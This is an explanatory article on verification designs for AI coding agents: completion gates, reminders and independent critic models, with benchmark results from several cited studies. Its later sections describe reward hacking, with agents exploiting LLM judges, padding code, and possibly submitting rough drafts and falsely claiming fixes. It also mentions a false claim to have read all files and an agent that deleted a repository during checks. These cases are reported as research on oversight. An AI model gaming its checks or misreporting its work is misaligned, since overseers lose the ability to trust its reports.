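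In the clearest case, an agent added a safeguard to a program, and all 62 tests passed. But with the chosen settings, the condition it checked could never be false, so the safeguard could never act. *Mutation testing*, which means deliberately breaking part of a program to see whether its tests fail, revealed the problem. Disabling the safeguard made only two tests fail, compared with 14 for another deliberate change.

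A gate for the contract review could have the same flaw. Suppose it requires the word "liability" in every notes file, and the department's template already contains the heading "Liability". Every file would pass, including one with no notes under the heading. The department could check for this flaw by deleting the notes on contract 27 from a finished review and running the gate again. If the review still passes, the gate isn't testing whether the notes exist.

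## Self-checks and independent review before work is accepted

A program cannot judge some things, such as whether the notes on contract 27 are right. For these, a developer can ask the agent to check its own work, or have a separate model, the *critic*, review the work and send it back to be fixed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 such designs. A *harness*, or agent framework, is the program that runs the agent's loop.

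Zhang and colleagues tested seven coding models from five developers on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs such as setting up a server, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. The models had three attempts per task. Without added checks, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 visual and interactive tasks such as making a playable game. Human raters compared each product made with added checks to one made without them, and did not know which was which.

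### Four points at which to check

| Layer | Designs | When it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | Before work begins | The prompt tells the agent to run its product and fix what fails |
| Reminders | 3 | During the work | A message after edits, or every few turns, asks for a check |
| Completion gates | 8 | When the agent tries to finish | A message sends the agent back to check or continue |
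| Independent review | 4 | Before the harness accepts the work | A critic tests the product and returns its findings |

Agents seldom checked each change unprompted. In the Terminal-Bench runs without added checks, only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model, were followed by a recognised checking command in a later turn before the next edit. Including checks in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3–16.5%. The true figures may be higher because the program that identified checking commands could have missed some. An agent may also have good reason to finish several edits before testing them.

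StateGate and IACDM use gates that inspect the work. At the completion gates in this study, the harness instead sends one fixed message regardless of the state of the work, then accepts the agent's next attempt to finish. Some messages are requests to reread or run the changes. Others are claims that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no check was run.

The critic starts with a fresh context and can run commands in the agent's working environment, but it must not change the product. It writes a checklist of the task's requirements, weighted from 1 to 3, then tests each requirement and records what it observed. If it objects, the agent gets one chance to revise, and in the standard design the harness accepts the revision without another review. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model from the same family as two of the seven agents.

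### Gains and costs

The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, across the designs in each layer. Cost is a multiple of the cost without added checks and includes the critic and any revisions.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench: gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
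| Gates that reject completion | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

The five gates that prompted a check without rejecting the work changed scores by +0.7 to +4.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to +4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. The best gate on both benchmarks also interrupted agents that had used 80% of their time. It cost 1.13 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and 1.20 times on SWE-bench Verified.

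On SWE-bench Verified, the best gate and the best critic produced almost the same gain, and the critic's advantage was its lower cost. That advantage depends on token prices. An output token from the critic cost less than a quarter as much as one from either of the two large Qwen agents, but four times as much as one from DeepSeek V4-Flash.

The gains also vary widely between models. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from review on SWE-bench Verified. Without that model, the average gains of the four critic designs on this benchmark fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points. With so few tasks, one extra success changes a single model's score by about a point, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

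For VisualBench, Zhang and colleagues report the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. Scores with a critic ranged from +13.2 to +23.8, compared with −3.2 for both instructions and reminders and +2.7 for a gate. Here too, much of the result comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic, while the other six models averaged between +3.6 and +12.7.

### Why blanket rejection is expensive

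A gate that rejects everything also makes agents resume work they had finished. After a rejection phrased as a user message, agents took a median of 12 to 19 further steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86–96% of runs. When they were instead asked to inspect their changes, they took 4 to 6 further steps and changed files in 38–66% of runs.

Suppose 60 of 100 contract reviews are right and 40 are wrong. We can then compare a gate that rejects all 100 with a critic that objects to half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones.

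| | Gate that rejects everything | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reviews reopened | 40 | 20 |
| Right reviews reopened | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong reviews repaired | 8 (20% of those reopened) | 10 (50%) |
| Right reviews spoiled | 3 (5% of those reopened) | 0.6 (5%) |
| Net gain | 5 | 9.4 |

The critic reopens 32 reviews instead of 100. The example assumes that the agent repairs more faults when it is told what is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found evidence for this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave coding agents chains of 20 requests and used hidden tests to detect failures the agents had missed. When they told two models only that verification had failed, the models repaired about 30% of these failures in the first round and 54–59% after eight. Naming the failed tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of feedback without that detail.

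False objections can do little damage. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. Even a critic with poor judgment can raise accuracy, because the agent gets another chance to fix wrong work and usually doesn't break work that was already correct.

### When checking made the result worse

Some added checks lowered accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points with a gate that prompted it to run and check its work, and Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 8.3 points when the user's request included a verification instruction.

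Two runs show how this can happen. The task required a server that publishes separate branches of a project. Qwen3.7-Max, told to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages. It tried to rebuild the set-up but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. On the same task, a gate led Kimi-K2.7-Code to publish test content and leave it in place. It had also passed without the gate.

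Other checks were harmless but tested the wrong thing. Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled, but missed that it had replaced words with ones the task did not allow. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a faster database query returned the right data, but not that the query was fast enough. In another run, GLM-5.2's critic found a real fault in a program, but too late for the agent to repair it before the run's 45-minute limit.

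A reviewer can do more damage if it rewrites the work without testing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which used 116 medium and hard programming problems, a reviewer read a draft program and wrote the final version without being able to run the draft.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
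| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |

Claude's drafts included 106 correct programs and only ten failures, so its reviewer could fix few programs and could break many. Claude alone had the best result and was the cheapest of the options that passed about 90% of the problems. It cost $0.23 per problem, while Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts cost $0.44 and passed slightly fewer. Paying for a better model to write the drafts may therefore be more worthwhile than paying for a reviewer.

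### What the critic should read

Zhang and colleagues varied how the critic chooses its checks and how much of the agent's work it sees. A *task-first* critic derives its checks from the requirements alone. A *claim-guided* critic also looks for the agent's assumptions and claims and tries to disprove each one. Each kind of critic sees either the agent's changes alone or the changes and the full trajectory.

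| Critic | Terminal-Bench: gain | Final accuracy | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided, changes only | 5.9 | 62.7% | 5.1 | 76.0% |
| Task-first, changes only | 6.9 | 62.0% | 6.6 | 77.5% |
| Claim-guided, trajectory | 8.4 | 63.5% | 6.1 | 77.0% |
| Task-first, trajectory | 9.5 | 64.6% | 3.9 | 74.9% |

The task-first critic with the trajectory did best on Terminal-Bench and worst on SWE-bench Verified. Even within one benchmark, the ranking can depend on whether critics are compared by gain or by final accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes had the smallest gain, but its agents ended with higher accuracy than those with the matching task-first critic. The rankings differ because Zhang and colleagues measured the claim-guided critic's gain from a baseline of 56.8% rather than 55.1%.

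Reading the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29–43% on the two coding benchmarks. On VisualBench, where every critic was claim-guided, those that saw only the changes did better. Requiring critics to look at the finished product helped those with the trajectory more (from +13.2 to +21.6) than those without it (from +21.2 to +23.8). Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default, which the cost results support more clearly than the accuracy results do.

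### Running a check instead of reading about one

A judge that reads an agent's report depends on what the agent chose to test and mention, and judges are poor at spotting false success from such reports. A critic that runs its own checks can produce evidence that isn't in the trajectory, for example by opening page 31 of contract 27.

In two tasks, a critic found failures that reading the agent's passing tests would not have directly revealed. In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. Without a critic, the pattern passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the task. In a run with a critic, the critic tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then repaired the pattern and passed. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate an accounting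 program into Python. Its critic tested a payment larger than the account balance and found that the new program wrote a minus sign that did not fit the original record format.

*OpenComputer* (2026) made a related comparison on 120 computer tasks. A language-model judge that read the agent's actions and screenshots agreed with human verdicts on 95 tasks, while a program that inspected the software's state agreed on 113. The program used checks written for each task, whereas a critic has to come up with its own.

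A reviewer that can run tests can still misjudge a program if it tests the wrong case. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review pairs of correct and incorrect programs written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, and did so in nearly every review. Seven accepted 77–95% of the incorrect programs. The other three, all GPT models, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both programs correctly in only 18.8% of pairs.

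This does not contradict the gains from Zhang and colleagues' critic. The agents that wrote the incorrect programs had considered them finished, so obvious faults were probably rare. Cuadron and Gupta also scored the verdict, while Zhang and colleagues scored the work after revision, where a false objection often only wastes time. For a check that gives a final yes or no, the accuracy of the verdict matters more.

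The score also depends on how reviewers are allowed to answer. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent could list several suspicions and did not have to decide whether to accept the program. Its top five findings included 71.9% of the known bugs. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before a change went into the software, but only 64.2% of those they discovered afterwards.

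### When the critic makes the same mistakes

A critic in a fresh context starts without the agent's reasoning, but it may misinterpret a requirement in the same way. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own incorrect programs, compared with 37–52% of other models' incorrect programs. The reviewers were not told which model had written the code, so the most likely explanation is that they made the same assumptions as the writer.

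A different model may notice different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents and compared what reviewers found. Two sets of reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, while reviews by different models overlapped by 37–46%. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

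Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more often when the models share a developer or a base architecture, but also when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If four critics all approve a report, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent approvals would be.

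Zhang and colleagues used the same critic throughout, so their results do not settle how much similarity between the agent and the critic matters. Averaged over the four designs, the two Qwen agents gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench and the other five agents gained 5.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen agents gained 2.6 points and the others gained 6.5. The Qwen agents also gained from most of the self-checks on Terminal-Bench, so their larger gain there may have little to do with the critic.

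Additional reviews by the same critic model did help on Terminal-Bench.

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics used less compute than four rounds because the agent received all their objections together and revised once. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2%, but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

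### If agents trained against the critic

Zhang and colleagues measured whether the final product was right. They did not measure deception or reward hacking. A critic can improve a product without making the agent's account of its work more honest. Their critic judged only the task's requirements. In the contract review, such a critic might correct the rating of contract 27 without objecting to the agent's false claim to have read all 40 files.

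The agents had also never trained against these critics, so they had no chance to learn the critics' weaknesses. Policies that train against a fixed judge can learn to exploit its errors. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent did this to a verifier that included a language-model judge, and the researchers had to revise the verifier.

Deceiving the critic gains the agent nothing if hidden tests determine the reward, although the agent might learn to leave the checking to the critic. But if the reward depends on the critic's approval, every error the critic makes becomes a possible shortcut. The standard design would have another weakness in training, because the harness accepts the revision without checking it again. An agent could learn to submit a rough draft, wait for the objection and then claim to have addressed it. If the gate always rejects the first attempt, the agent could also learn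 that rejection gives no information about the work.

A judge may be harder to exploit if it runs the product. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained models to build web pages with different judges. Judges that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer code, and the models learned to write more of it. With a judge that interacted with the pages in a live browser, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on separate test tasks. The judge still tried only a limited set of actions, so a model might eventually learn to make only those actions work.

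The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. In training on software bugs, the team used a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, and repeatedly updated it as new shortcuts appeared. The share of tasks that models solved while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The monitor that set the penalties also produced these figures, so both would leave out any shortcuts it did not detect. *ExecuCritic* (2026) takes a related approach, training the critic alongside the coding model and tying the critic's scores to the results of running the code.

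Training agents with a critic's approval as the reward could also change which information the critic should receive. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study had not learned to write for the critic. With that reward, their explanations would become a way to influence its verdict, and a critic that read only the task and the product would be less exposed to them.
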